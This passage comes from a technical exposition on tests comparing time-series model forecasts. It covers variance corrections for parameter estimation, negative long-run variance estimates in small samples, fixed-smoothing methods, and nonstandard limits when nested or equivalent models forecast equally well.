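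Rivers and Vuong distinguish estimates that optimise the measure used for the comparison from estimates that do not. If a model's estimates optimise the measure, the measure's gradient is zero at those estimates, so the variance needs no correction. This applies to Vuong's 1989 test, which compares likelihoods after maximum likelihood fitting, and to one-step comparisons of squared error. Golden (2003), in *Discrepancy Risk Model Selection Test Theory for Comparing Possibly Misspecified or Nonnested*, also uses estimates that minimise the measure, apart from a penalty term that becomes negligible as the sample grows. Golden describes the paper's time series result as a special case of Rivers and Vuong's, with assumptions that are much easier to understand and check.

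Multi-step comparisons of models fitted in the usual way need the correction. Comparisons that estimate economic models by one criterion and measure their fit by another generally need it too. For example, Kurmanj's dissertation, *Noise Ratio As a Non-Nested Model Selection Tool*, estimates models by the generalised method of moments (GMM), which brings certain sample averages as close as possible to their theoretical values. It then compares the models by how much of their error a set of other variables can predict, a quantity that the estimates do not minimise.

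Rivers and Vuong also consider how to estimate the variance, which their tests require. One general approach is to add a correction to each period's loss difference and estimate the long-run variance of the result. In the MA(1) example, the corrected loss difference is

e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ² + 0.256 ( WₜWₜ₋₁ − 0.4Wₜ² ).

The last term has mean zero, and its average over the sample is approximately the gradient times the estimation error. The long-run variance of the whole expression is V. This approach does not require a Gaussian series, but the analyst has to derive the correction for each model and choose a method for estimating the long-run variance. A later test of similar generality, in Choi and Kiefer's *Improving robust model selection tests for dynamic models* (2010), uses an estimate that allows for unknown correlation over time.

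McElroy and Findley cover far fewer cases, but they give explicit formulas for the variance and its estimate in those cases. They also cover ARIMA models for nonstationary series, which the earlier work on these tests did not. Their approach is easier to apply when comparing two ARIMA models on a Gaussian series, because the analyst does not have to derive anything or choose a number of lags. Only the general approach is suitable for nonlinear models or for financial series in which large shocks cluster.

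Rivers and Vuong's general framework applies only when the models are "essentially nonnested". Hall and Pelletier (2011), in *Nonnested Testing in Models Estimated via Generalized Method of Moments*, studied the statistic when it compares the minimised GMM criteria of two models. If both models are incorrect, the statistic has a standard normal limit under the null hypothesis, but the ranking of the models can depend on the weight the analyst gives each sample average. If both are correct, the limit is not normal.

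### The power study

McElroy and Findley measured how often their tests detect a real difference. They simulated an MA(1) with coefficient 0.5, an MA(1) with coefficient 0.8, and an MA(2) with coefficients 0.25 and 0.5. They then fitted an AR(1), an MA(1) and an MA(2) to each series.

A correct model has a one-step-ahead mean squared error of 1. The AR(1) model's is 1.05 for the first MA(1) series, 1.2498 for the second, and 1.205 for the MA(2) series. The MA(1) model is also incorrect for the MA(2) series, with a mean squared error of 1.25. McElroy and Findley left out an MA(1) series with coefficient 0.2 because the AR(1) model's mean squared error for it is only 1.0015, too close to 1 for a test to detect the difference.

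The table shows results for undifferenced series of 100 observations. The gap is the AR(1)'s mean squared error minus the other model's. The last column shows how often one-sided tests at the 5% level using V̂, V̂_c and V̂_DM, in that order, favoured the more accurate model.

| Series | AR(1) against | h | Gap | √V | √V_c | √V_DM | Rejections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA(1), 0.5 | MA(1) | 1 | 0.050 | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.453 | 21.0 / 19.3 / 12.4 |
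| MA(1), 0.8 | MA(1) | 1 | 0.250 | 0.937 | 0.937 | 1.060 | 82.3 / 76.3 / 68.9 |
| MA(2) | MA(1) | 1 | −0.045 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.327 | 11.5 / 11.4 / 26.6 |
| MA(2) | MA(2) | 1 | 0.205 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.952 | 74.9 / 71.3 / 66.4 |
| MA(1), 0.5 | MA(1) | 2 | 0.032 | 0.329 | 0.454 | 0.454 | 25.2 / 19.5 / 17.8 |
| MA(1), 0.8 | MA(1) | 2 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 47.6 / 23.6 / 22.6 |
| MA(2) | MA(1) | 2 | −0.073 | 0.701 | 0.259 | 0.238 | 8.7 / 96.9 / 94.7 |
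| MA(2) | MA(2) | 2 | 0.177 | 0.910 | 0.859 | 0.891 | 67.7 / 67.1 / 58.1 |

Power depends mainly on the gap divided by the standard deviation. For the MA(1) series with coefficient 0.8, accounting for parameter estimation two steps ahead reduces the limiting standard deviation from 0.925 to 0.584 and doubles the rejection rate. One step ahead, where V and V_c are equal, the test using V̂ still rejects slightly more often. The usual test's 26.6% rejection rate for the MA(2) series is not a real advantage, because V_DM is too small there.

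The test's power rises quickly as the series gets longer. For the one-step comparison on the MA(1) series with coefficient 0.8, the test using V̂ detected the difference 35% of the time with 50 observations and 99% of the time with 200. McElroy and Findley also compared two-step forecasts of series that need differencing once or twice, and there V̂ had a smaller advantage over V̂_c. For the same MA(1) component and 100 observations, the rejection rates using V̂ and V̂_c were 36% and 32% with one difference, and 57% and 50% with two.

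Accounting for estimation greatly reduces power in one of the two-step comparisons, between the AR(1) and MA(1) on the MA(2) series. The test using V̂ rejects the null hypothesis 8.7% of the time with 100 observations and only 0.4% with 50, which is below the nominal level even though the null is false. With V̂_c, the rates are 96.9% and 72.9%. McElroy and Findley attribute the low power to the large ratio of V to V_c, but the form of the loss difference suggests a more specific reason.

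The MA(1) forecasts zero at two steps and the AR(1) forecasts φ̂²Wₜ, so the difference in their average squared errors is

φ̂² × ( φ̂²γ̂₀ − 2γ̂₂ ),

where γ̂₀ and γ̂₂ are sample autocovariances. The factor φ̂² affects the size of the difference but not its sign. It also appears in √V̂_c, so it cancels in the t-ratio. It does not cancel when the denominator uses V̂, which includes the uncertainty about φ̂². That uncertainty matters for estimating how much better the AR(1) is, but not for deciding which model is better.

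The test using V̂_c does not seem to get its high power in this comparison from rejecting too often. The two models are equally accurate at two steps when ρ₂ = ρ₁²/2, as in an MA(2) series with autocorrelations of 0.4 and 0.08. V is then about 69% of V_c, so a one-sided 5% test using V̂_c rejects only 2.4% of the time in large samples. V̂_c is the better choice for this comparison, even though V is the correct variance.

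The rest of the study's results favour V̂, but McElroy and Findley checked the tests' size (how often they reject a true null hypothesis) only one step ahead. The two-step power comparisons would be more convincing if they had also checked size two steps ahead.

### Four published series

McElroy and Findley also applied the three tests to four series from textbooks:

- Series A is the set of chemical concentration readings from earlier sections, with a recommended ARIMA(0,1,1).
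- Series B has 369 daily closing prices of IBM stock from 1961 and 1962. The recommended models are an ARIMA(0,1,0) and an ARIMA(0,1,1).
- Series C is the set of chemical temperature readings from the previous section. The recommended models are an ARIMA(1,1,0) and an ARIMA(0,2,2).
- Series D has 78 daily values of the Dow Jones Utilities Index from 1972. The recommended model is an ARIMA(0,1,2).

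For each series and order of differencing, they compared every pair among six models at horizons of one, two and three steps. They treated a statistic of at least 1.64 in absolute value as significant, which is a two-sided test at the 10% level. By the V̂ test, no competitor significantly outperformed a recommended model. The recommended models for Series A, C and D significantly outperformed some of their competitors, but no difference was significant for Series B.

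The tests often disagreed. Positive values in the table favour model 2.

| Series | h | Model 1 | Model 2 | V̂ | V̂_c | V̂_DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (0,1,1) | (0,1,2) | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.52 |
| C | 3 | (0,2,0) | (0,2,2) | 1.27 | 1.93 | 2.08 |
| D | 1 | (0,1,0) | (0,1,2) | 2.11 | 1.60 | 2.37 |
| C | 1 | (1,2,1) | (0,2,2) | 0.69 | 2.80 | 1.88 |
| D | 3 | (0,1,0) | (1,1,1) | 2.35 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
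| A | 1 | (1,1,0) | (1,1,1) | −6.52 | −3.74 | −3.03 |

The V̂_c and V̂ tests give different results most often for three-step forecasts of Series C after two differences. Of the ten pairs of models that exclude the ARIMA(1,2,1), the V̂_c test finds a significant difference in nine and the V̂ test in none.

McElroy and Findley describe many of the significant results from V̂_c and V̂_DM as spurious because V̂ does not confirm them. This is circular if the purpose is to find out which test works best. Agreement with the textbooks is also weak evidence, because nobody knows which model forecasts these series best, and a test that always favoured the textbook model would be useless. The models recommended for Series C have different orders of differencing, so the theorem's assumptions cannot hold for both. If one difference is enough, a second puts the best moving average model at the edge of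 its permitted range.

The results for models with one autoregressive and one moving average coefficient also look wrong. For Series A, all three tests strongly favour the ARIMA(1,1,0) over the ARIMA(1,1,1) at one step. But the ARIMA(1,1,0) is a special case of the ARIMA(1,1,1), so the larger model's in-sample error should be no greater when both are fitted as well as possible, apart from minor start-up effects. V̂ and V̂_c should also nearly agree at one step. They do when McElroy and Findley compare the ARIMA(1,1,0) with the ARIMA(0,1,1), giving statistics of 2.57 and 2.56, but here they give −6.52 and −3.74. Most likely, the fitting procedure stopped before reaching the best estimates, or the calculations for this model contain an error.

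The textbook choices have less support without the comparisons that involve this type of model. For Series D, the recommended model still significantly outperforms only the ARIMA(0,1,0), which is nested in it. Nine of the fifteen pairs for each order of differencing are nested. If two nested models are equally accurate one step ahead, V is zero and the statistic does not have the usual normal limit.

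## Estimating the variance from loss differences in short samples

Both V̂_c and V̂ depend on the form of the fitted models. An analyst can instead estimate the variance from the n loss differences alone by combining their sample autocovariances into an estimate of the long-run variance. The calculation is the same whether the forecasts come from ARIMA models, neural networks or a survey, and it works for both absolute and squared errors.

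For a Gaussian series, the long-run variance of the squared-error loss differences equals V_c. For other series, such as those where large shocks come in runs, the two can differ, and the long-run variance is then the right one for models with fixed parameters. An estimate of the long-run variance has this advantage only if it includes enough lags. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, point out that runs of large errors add autocorrelation to the loss differences at longer lags.

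The method does not account for the effect of estimating the models' parameters. An error in a coefficient shifts the average loss difference, but the autocovariances measure deviations from that average, so they do not reflect the shift. The estimate is therefore suitable for one-step forecasts, where V equals V_c. For longer horizons, it is generally unsuitable unless the analyst first adds the correction from the previous section to each loss difference.

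### Negative variance estimates

The usual variance estimate sums the autocovariances of the loss differences up to lag h − 1 with equal weights. It omits correlation at longer lags, and in a short sample it can be negative, in which case the t-ratio cannot be computed.

The deviations of the loss differences from their sample mean add up to zero. Squaring that sum and dividing by n gives

γ̂(0) + 2γ̂(1) + 2γ̂(2) + … + 2γ̂(n − 1) = 0.

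Sample autocovariances computed around the sample mean sum to zero over all positive and negative lags. Since γ̂(0) is positive, the rest must have a negative total, even if the loss differences are uncorrelated. A sum that includes most of the lags is therefore close to zero on average and can easily be negative by chance. With eight independent loss differences and a cutoff at lag 5, its expected value is only 9% of the true variance.

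Diebold and Mariano thought negative estimates would be rare, but the early evidence for this came from forecasts at most two steps ahead. Harvey and colleagues simulated longer horizons, with 10,000 samples for each setting. The table shows how often the estimate was negative when the forecast errors were uncorrelated and both forecasts were equally accurate.

| Horizon | 8 forecasts | 16 forecasts | 32 forecasts | 64 forecasts |
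|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 6.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 35.2% | 17.5% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 42.2% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

With strongly correlated errors, the figures in the last row fall to 36.7%, 12.1%, 2.4% and 0.1%. Harvey and colleagues cite four published studies that applied the test to samples this small, with fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six periods or more. One of these studies used 21 forecasts of euro area inflation 12 quarters ahead. In simulations matched to it, about a third of the variance estimates were negative.

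Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero. The t-ratio is then infinite, so a two-sided test always rejects the null hypothesis. Harvey and colleagues compared this with several other remedies. The results below are for 16 forecasts made six steps ahead, using two-sided tests at the 10% level. To compare power fairly, Harvey and colleagues used simulated critical values that made each test reject a true null hypothesis exactly 10% of the time.

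| Remedy | Size, uncorrelated errors | Size, strongly correlated errors | Power, uncorrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| If negative, reject | 34.0% | 27.7% | – |
| If negative, do not reject | 12.3% | 15.6% | 44.1% |
| If negative, use γ̂(0) alone | 14.5% | 20.8% | 54.5% |
| If negative, use declining weights | 19.6% | 21.8% | 50.6% |
| Always use declining weights | 22.7% | 31.2% | 67.7% |
| Always use a weighted periodogram | 9.2% | 11.8% | 63.2% |

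The weighted periodogram test did best overall for multi-step forecasts. Its variance estimate cannot be negative, and its critical values allow for the noise in that estimate. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) applied the test to forecast comparisons.

For one-step forecasts, the usual estimate is γ̂(0), which, like the weighted periodogram estimate, cannot be negative. Harvey and colleagues recommend using it with a small correction because it gives the test more power, 82% with 16 forecasts compared with 66% for the weighted periodogram. But they simulated independent one-step loss differences, and loss differences are generally not independent when two incorrect models are equally accurate.

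### The 1997 correction

The correction comes from Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997). They multiply the Diebold–Mariano t-ratio by the square root of

( n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n ) / n

and compare the result with critical values from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For independent loss differences, this fraction is exactly the expected value of the variance estimate divided by the true variance. With n = 8 and h = 6 it is 0.094, the 9% calculated above. For correlated loss differences, the correction is only approximate.

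With 40 forecasts made four steps ahead, the correction multiplies the t-ratio by 0.91 and raises the 5% critical value from 1.96 to 2.02. But it cannot make up for the omitted lags. In the running example, with 100 observations and one-step forecasts, the t-ratio should be multiplied by 0.823, but the correction multiplies it by 0.995.

### Kernel weights and bandwidth

A kernel estimate gives the autocovariances weights that usually decline as the lag grows:

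γ̂(0) + 2 Σ k(j/M) γ̂(j), summed over j from 1 to n − 1.

The function k is the kernel, and M is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weights fall. The Bartlett kernel gives lag j a weight of 1 − j/M if j is below M and zero otherwise. With M = 4, for example, lags 1 to 3 have weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Economists usually call the resulting variance estimate a Newey–West estimate.

Bartlett weights prevent a negative variance estimate because the estimate is a sum of squares divided by nM. Each square is the squared total of a run of M consecutive deviations from the mean. The sum covers every such run, including those that extend past the ends of the sample, where zeros fill the gaps.

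For the estimate to be consistent, M must grow without limit while M/n goes to zero. A growing bandwidth eventually captures all the true correlation, and keeping it small relative to n limits the noise from poorly estimated autocovariances. These conditions do not determine M in any particular sample. Both 0.75 times the cube root of n, a common textbook rule, and 1.3√n satisfy them, but for 200 observations the first gives a bandwidth of 5 and the second gives 19.

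The running example shows why consistency is not enough. The true long-run variance is 1.535. If we knew the true autocovariances, Bartlett weights would give 1.32 with M = 4 and 1.47 with M = 13, so the larger bandwidth would be better. In practice, subtracting the sample mean lowers the estimate further, especially with larger bandwidths. With 100 observations, the expected estimates are about 1.26 and 1.27, and the estimate with M = 13 is noisier. The usual critical value of 1.96 doesn't account for the downward bias or the noise.

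Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, measured how often a nominal 5% test of a regression coefficient rejects a true hypothesis with 200 observations, the textbook bandwidth and normal critical values. The rejection rates were 8.8%, 11.4% and 18.0% when the series whose long-run variance the test estimates had the autocorrelations of an AR(1) with coefficient 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively.

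### Fixed-smoothing methods

Fixed-smoothing methods do not require a consistent variance estimate. Their critical values account for the randomness of the estimate, as those from Student's t distribution do for a small sample of independent, normally distributed observations.

In the fixed-b version, due to Kiefer and Vogelsang, the ratio b = M/n stays constant as n grows. The variance estimate then does not settle down to the true long-run variance. Its limit is the true variance multiplied by a random factor, whose distribution depends only on b and the kernel. The limiting distribution of the t-ratio therefore involves no unknown quantities. For a two-sided 5% test with Bartlett weights, the critical value is approximately

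1.9600 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³.

With 100 observations, the critical value is 2.08 for M = 4 and 2.35 for M = 13. The analyst computes the same t-ratio and changes only the critical value.

Other fixed-smoothing estimates lead to ordinary t distributions. The equal-weighted cosine estimate multiplies the loss differences dₜ by slow cosine waves and adds up the products:

cⱼ = √(2/n) Σ dₜ cos( πj(t − ½)/n ).

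The variance estimate is the average of c₁², c₂², …, c_B². Each wave sums to zero over the sample, so adding a constant to every loss difference does not change the estimate. Because the waves are slow, each squared term has an expected value close to the spectral density at frequency zero, which is the long-run variance. In large samples, the terms are nearly independent of each other and of the sample mean, so the t-ratio approximately follows a t distribution with B degrees of freedom.

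The weighted periodogram estimate averages the periodogram of the loss differences at the m lowest nonzero frequencies, 2π/n, 4π/n, ..., 2πm/n. Each periodogram value contains one cosine term and one sine term, so the t distribution has 2m degrees of freedom.

Ibragimov and Müller proposed a block t-test that avoids estimating the long-run variance directly. The analyst divides the sample into q consecutive blocks, averages the loss differences in each, and runs an ordinary t-test on the q averages, with q − 1 degrees of freedom. The blocks must be long enough for their averages to be nearly independent.

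All of these methods still require a choice of smoothing. A larger Bartlett bandwidth, or fewer cosine terms, periodogram values or blocks, usually brings the size closer to the nominal level but reduces power. Lazarus and colleagues chose their rules by minimising

0.9 × (size distortion)² + 0.1 × (maximum power loss)²,

where the power loss is relative to a test that uses the true variance. For an AR(1) with coefficient 0.7, this gives M = 1.3√n for Bartlett weights and B = 0.4n^(2/3) for the cosine estimate. In their regression simulations, these rules reduced the 18.0% rejection rate to 10.8% and 9.7%. This is much better but still about twice the nominal level.

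### Forty quarters of growth forecasts

*ForeComp* applies seven tests to forecasts of US output growth from the first quarter of 2007 to the last quarter of 2016. It compares the Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimate for the current quarter with a no-change forecast. The loss difference is the no-change forecast's squared error minus the survey's, so a positive statistic favours the survey.

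| Variance estimate or test | Setting | Statistic | 5% critical value | Rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance only | lag 0 | 2.79 | 1.96 | yes |
| Variance only, 1997 correction | lag 0 | 2.76 | 2.02 | yes |
| Bartlett, normal critical value | M = 4 | 2.24 | 1.96 | yes |
| Bartlett, fixed-b | M = 9 | 2.26 | 2.64 | no |
| Equal-weighted cosine | B = 4 | 1.83 | 2.78 | no |
| Weighted periodogram | m = 3 | 1.98 | 2.45 | no |
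| Block t-test | q = 5 | 2.15 | 2.78 | no |

The rule M = 1.3√n gives 8.2 for 40 quarters, which rounds up to 9. Then b = 9/40 = 0.225, and the fixed-b critical value is

1.9600 + 0.6681 + 0.0211 − 0.0061 = 2.64.

The two Bartlett statistics are almost equal, so the tests' different results come from their critical values. Even with M = 4, the fixed-b critical value is 2.26, slightly above the statistic of 2.24. When *ForeComp* repeats the fixed-b test over a range of bandwidths, the test rejects only at M = 1, 2 and 3.

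*ForeComp* recommends relying on the fixed-smoothing results when the tests disagree like this. That is reasonable, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks in the last column. At the 10% level, all the fixed-smoothing tests except the cosine test reject. The longer period from 1987 to 2016 (120 quarters) also provides strong evidence of the survey's advantage. Coroneo and Iacone found statistics of 4.47 with Bartlett weights and 5.21 with the weighted periodogram, both significant at the 5% level with fixed-smoothing critical values. The 40 quarters are probably too few to show this advantage clearly.

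The omitted correlation matters more in another of Coroneo and Iacone's comparisons, which covers current-quarter forecasts of unemployment over the same 40 quarters. The variance-only statistic is 2.83, but using a Bartlett estimate with M = 6 reduces it to 1.81. The loss differences have autocorrelations of 0.67 and 0.30 at the first two lags, mainly because the errors of the no-change forecast are strongly autocorrelated. Adjusting for sample size would not correct the 2.83, because its denominator ignores this correlation.

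### Simulated size and power

*ForeComp* also reports simulations in which one forecast is always zero and the other is the average of the most recent 25 to 175 values. The mean of the series is chosen to make the two forecasts equally accurate. Neighbouring averages share most of their data, so the loss differences can be correlated at lags up to 174, far beyond h − 1.

The table shows rejection rates for nominal 5% tests, based on 5,000 simulated samples per setting. The power figures are for one-step forecasts and again use critical values adjusted to give each test the correct size.

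| Test | Size, n = 75, h = 1 | Size, n = 75, h = 12 | Size, n = 1,000, h = 12 | Power, n = 75 | Power, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at lag h − 1 | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.0% | 8.6% | 75.1% |
| Same, 1997 correction | 4.2% | 10.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% | 75.1% |
| Bartlett, small M, normal | 5.9% | 12.7% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 76.6% |
| Bartlett, large M, normal | 9.9% | 11.8% | 5.0% | 12.7% | 80.6% |
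| Bartlett, large M, fixed-b | 4.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% | 12.7% | 80.6% |
| Equal-weighted cosine | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 12.1% | 81.2% |
| Block t-test, q = 5 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 12.4% | 56.8% |

A larger bandwidth does not solve the problem by itself. With 75 one-step forecasts and normal critical values, raising the bandwidth M from 4 to 12 increases the rejection rate from 5.9% to 9.9%. Using fixed-b critical values with the same M = 12 statistic lowers the rate to 4.4%. Because the two large-bandwidth tests share a statistic and differ only in their critical values, they have identical power after size adjustment.

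*ForeComp* concludes that better size control does not meaningfully reduce power. The table supports this for the Bartlett and cosine tests, but the block test loses a lot of power with 1,000 forecasts. Power can also drop sharply in very small samples with independent loss differences, as it did in Harvey and colleagues' one-step results, where it fell from 82% to 66%. With 75 forecasts, no test in the table has much power, so the shortage of data matters more than the choice of variance estimate.

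In a second set of simulations, the loss differences are uncorrelated beyond lag h − 1, so the usual cutoff is correct. With 75 forecasts made 12 steps ahead, the usual test still rejects 15.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the fixed-b test. With 1,000 one-step forecasts, the usual test is almost exact, rejecting 4.9% of the time, while the fixed-b test rejects 6.8% of the time and the five-block test 9.6%.

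These simulations leave out the weighted periodogram test, which Coroneo and Iacone simulated separately. They compared a forecast of zero with forecasts from a regression refitted to a moving window of data, and varied the correlation in the regression's errors. At the highest correlation, with 120 forecasts, the variance-only test rejected a true null hypothesis 13% of the time. The fixed-b and weighted periodogram tests rejected it close to 5% of the time, even with 40 forecasts.

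### From held-out forecasts to in-sample errors

*ForeComp*, Harvey and colleagues, and Coroneo and Iacone all compare held-out forecasts. Coroneo and Iacone assume that each forecast is fitted to a limited amount of data even as the number of forecasts grows, as when an analyst always refits a model to the latest 50 observations. Every loss difference then includes estimation error, and the test compares forecasting methods, including how they estimate their parameters. In-sample errors come from a single fit to all n observations, so this assumption fails and the results need a different justification.

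For one-step forecasts, there is a good argument that fixed-smoothing methods carry over. These methods depend on the running totals of the loss differences, not only on the final total. The mean squared one-step error has zero slope at the pseudo-true parameter values, so using estimated parameters changes each running total by a bounded amount, which is negligible after division by √n. The loss differences must also be stationary, with correlation that dies out quickly enough and a positive long-run variance.

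A simulation by Harvey and colleagues is consistent with this argument, though it also uses held-out data. They fitted two regressions by least squares to 40 or 80 observations and compared the regressions' squared forecast errors. Estimating the parameters has no first-order effect in this case either, and the test sizes were nearly the same as in their simulations without estimated parameters.

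At longer horizons, the analyst has to apply the fixed-smoothing method to the corrected loss differences, because changing the bandwidth or the critical values does not account for estimation. In the earlier two-step comparison where V was about seven times V_c, using the raw loss differences would make the denominator too small by a factor of about 2.7.

Choi and Kiefer developed fixed-b tests for choosing between estimated dynamic models. These tests are closer to the in-sample setting than tests that take the forecasts as given. The working paper version, *Robust Model Selection in Dynamic Models*, describes the method as a generalisation of an earlier test by Lien and Vuong. In simulations with moderate sample sizes, critical values from fixed-b theory and from the bootstrap, which resamples the data, were both "markedly superior" to the normal approximation. Choi and Kiefer also compared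 two exchange rate models and found that the normal approximation appeared to exaggerate how well the data could distinguish between them.

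## When the variance is zero: nested and overlapping models

Every t-ratio so far requires a positive limiting variance. If two models are model equivalent, meaning that they are the same model at their pseudo-true values, the loss difference at those values is zero in every period, so its variance is also zero, or degenerate. The t-ratio still has a limiting distribution, but it is generally not standard normal, so a test with normal critical values may reject almost never or far too often, depending on the models.

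### Why the ratio breaks down

V_c is the integral of f²(g₁ − g₂)², divided by π, so it is zero only if f(g₁ − g₂) is zero at almost every frequency. The spectral density f is positive at almost every frequency when the past does not determine the future exactly, so V_c is zero only if g₁ equals g₂. The two models then have the same mean squared error. For one-step forecasts, a model's spectral density at its pseudo-true value is its mean squared error divided by g, so the two models also have the same spectral density. McElroy notes that the variance is zero if and only if the models are model equivalent.

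At longer horizons, V_c can be zero even when the two models differ. In the earlier example, the AR(1) and the gapped AR(2) make the same two-step forecast, so their two-step loss difference is zero in every period, although their one-step forecasts differ.

Fitted models almost never coincide exactly, so an analyst can compute the t-ratio without noticing a problem. Suppose the series is white noise, so the coefficients of the AR(1) and the gapped AR(2) both converge to zero. The fitted coefficients are the first two sample autocorrelations, r₁ and r₂. If the sample variance is 1, the average loss difference is r₂² − r₁², and its estimated standard error is about 2√(r₁² + r₂²)/√n.

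With 100 observations, r₁ and r₂ might be 0.10 and 0.15. The average loss difference is then 0.0125, its standard error is 0.036 and the t-ratio is 0.35. With 10,000 observations, typical autocorrelations are a tenth as large, say 0.010 and 0.015. The average loss difference and its standard error shrink at the same rate, here by a factor of 100, so the t-ratio is still 0.35.

In this example, √n r₁ and √n r₂ behave like independent standard normal variables in large samples. If we treat them as the coordinates of a random point at distance R from the origin and at angle a, the t-ratio is −½R cos 2a. All angles are equally likely, so R cos 2a has the same distribution as R cos a, which is standard normal because it is one of the point's coordinates. In the limit, the t-ratio is therefore distributed as half a standard normal variable. A nominal 5% test rejects only when a standard normal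 variable is beyond ±3.92, which happens about once in 11,000 samples.

### McElroy's limit theorem

McElroy's Theorem 1 gives the limit for the statistic LR = log σ̂₁² − log σ̂₂² when two models, nested or nonnested, forecast equally well one step ahead. For nested models, model 1 is the smaller one, so LR is never negative.

| Models | Statistic | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nested, smaller model correct | n LR | chi-square, one degree of freedom per extra coefficient |
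| Nested, both incorrect | n LR | weighted sum of independent chi-squares |
| Nonnested, not model equivalent | √n LR | normal, with the variance given earlier |
| Nonnested, model equivalent | n LR | weighted sum of chi-squares, with positive and negative weights |

The weights depend on two matrices. M is the Hessian of the discrepancy D, as before, and H is a generalised information matrix:

H = (1/2π) ∫ (f/f_θ)² ∇log f_θ ∇′log f_θ dλ.

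For nested models, the weights are the eigenvalues of H₂^½ (M₂⁻¹ − M₁⁻¹) H₂^½, where zeros fill out M₁⁻¹ to the size of M₂⁻¹. If the smaller model is correct, M equals H and every nonzero weight is 1, which gives the ordinary chi-square limit. For equivalent nonnested models, the weights are the eigenvalues of

Q = K^½ B K^½,

where B has −M₁⁻¹ and M₂⁻¹ as its diagonal blocks, and K extends H to the parameters of both models.

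An earlier example shows why the weights matter for nested models. When an analyst fits an AR(1) and an AR(2) to an MA(2) series with coefficients 0.598 and 0.5, both converge to the same incorrect AR(1). In the limit, n LR is a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, multiplied by a weight of 1.64. A test that uses the usual 5% critical value of 3.84 therefore rejects about 13% of the time, although the AR(2)'s extra coefficient does not improve its forecasts in the limit. The correct critical value is 6.31. McElroy warns that a significant chi-square test is evidence that the smaller model is incorrect, but not that the larger one forecasts better.

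The t-ratio has the opposite problem with nested models. When the smaller model is correct, the t-ratio in large samples is half the square root of the chi-square statistic, so the test rejects much too rarely with normal critical values. For example, if an analyst compares white noise with an AR(1) on 100 observations and finds r₁ = 0.25, the chi-square statistic is 6.5, significant at the 5% level, but the t-ratio is only about 1.25.

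For nonnested models, McElroy's Corollary 1 gives the limit of the t-ratio √n LR/√V̂, where V̂ is the variance estimate for the log version of the test. The limit is standard normal if the models are distinct. If they are equivalent, the corollary gives

Z′QZ / √(2Z′Q²Z),

where Z is a vector of independent standard normal variables. The limit exists because V̂ shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The 2 under the square root appears to be a mistake for 4. One factor of two comes from the squared periodogram, whose mean is 2f², and another from the variance of the parameter estimates. In the white noise example, where Q has weights of −1 and 1, using 4 gives half of a standard normal variable, as found above, while using 2 gives a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 0.5. McElroy's simulations also fit the 4 better. For a series close to white noise, a nominal 10% test rejected between 0.3% and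 0.6% of the time. The calculated rate for white noise is 0.1% with a 4 and 2.0% with a 2.

### Size near model equivalence

McElroy compared the AR(1) and the gapped AR(2) on simulated MA(2) series for which they are exactly forecast equivalent. The second moving average coefficient, τ₂, ranged from close to zero, where the models are nearly equivalent, to −0.382. Each setting had 1,000 series. The table shows how often a two-sided test at the nominal 5% level rejected the true null hypothesis, and the common value of the series' first two autocorrelations.

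| τ₂ | Autocorrelations | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.032 | −0.03 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| −0.082 | −0.08 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| −0.132 | −0.13 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| −0.182 | −0.17 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| −0.232 | −0.20 | 2.6% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| −0.382 | −0.25 | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.7% |

The models are exactly equivalent only when τ₂ = 0, which is not the case in any row, so the t-ratio has a standard normal limit in every row. But that limit can be a poor approximation in samples of ordinary size. When the autocorrelations are small, the t-ratio is at most half of √n × √(r₁² + r₂²), so this product must exceed 3.92 before the test can reject. With 300 observations and the true autocorrelations in place of r₁ and r₂, the product is 0.8 in the first row and 5.0 in the fifth.

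The same limit on the t-ratio reduces power. In McElroy's simulations, which cover the whole range of MA(2) series, power is high at the corners of the range and low around white noise. For example, if the data come from an AR(1) with φ = 0.2, the t-ratio is typically about −0.1√n, so it takes nearly 400 observations for the test to favour the AR(1) half the time.

### Ruling out equivalence by argument

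In the earlier retail sales example, the test statistic was −0.017, and McElroy had to justify using normal critical values. The seasonal model has two autoregressive coefficients and the moving average part (1 − θB)(1 − ΘB¹²), where B shifts the series back by one month. The other model is a moving average with a coefficient only at lag 13.

The two spectral densities can be equal only if the autoregressive coefficients are zero. The product (1 − θB)(1 − ΘB¹²) has terms at lags 1, 12 and 13. The other model has no terms at lags 1 and 12, so θ and Θ must both be zero. The term at lag 13 is then zero too, so the models can be equivalent only if both are white noise. McElroy excluded this case by restricting the lag-13 coefficient to values strictly between 0 and 1.

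The restriction alone is weak support for the normal approximation because it permits a coefficient of 0.01, and in the simulations nearly equivalent models cause almost the same trouble as exactly equivalent ones. The estimate of 0.26 is better evidence, since it is roughly three and a half standard errors from zero. In any case, a statistic of −0.017 is far from significant under either limiting distribution.

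### Vuong's pretest

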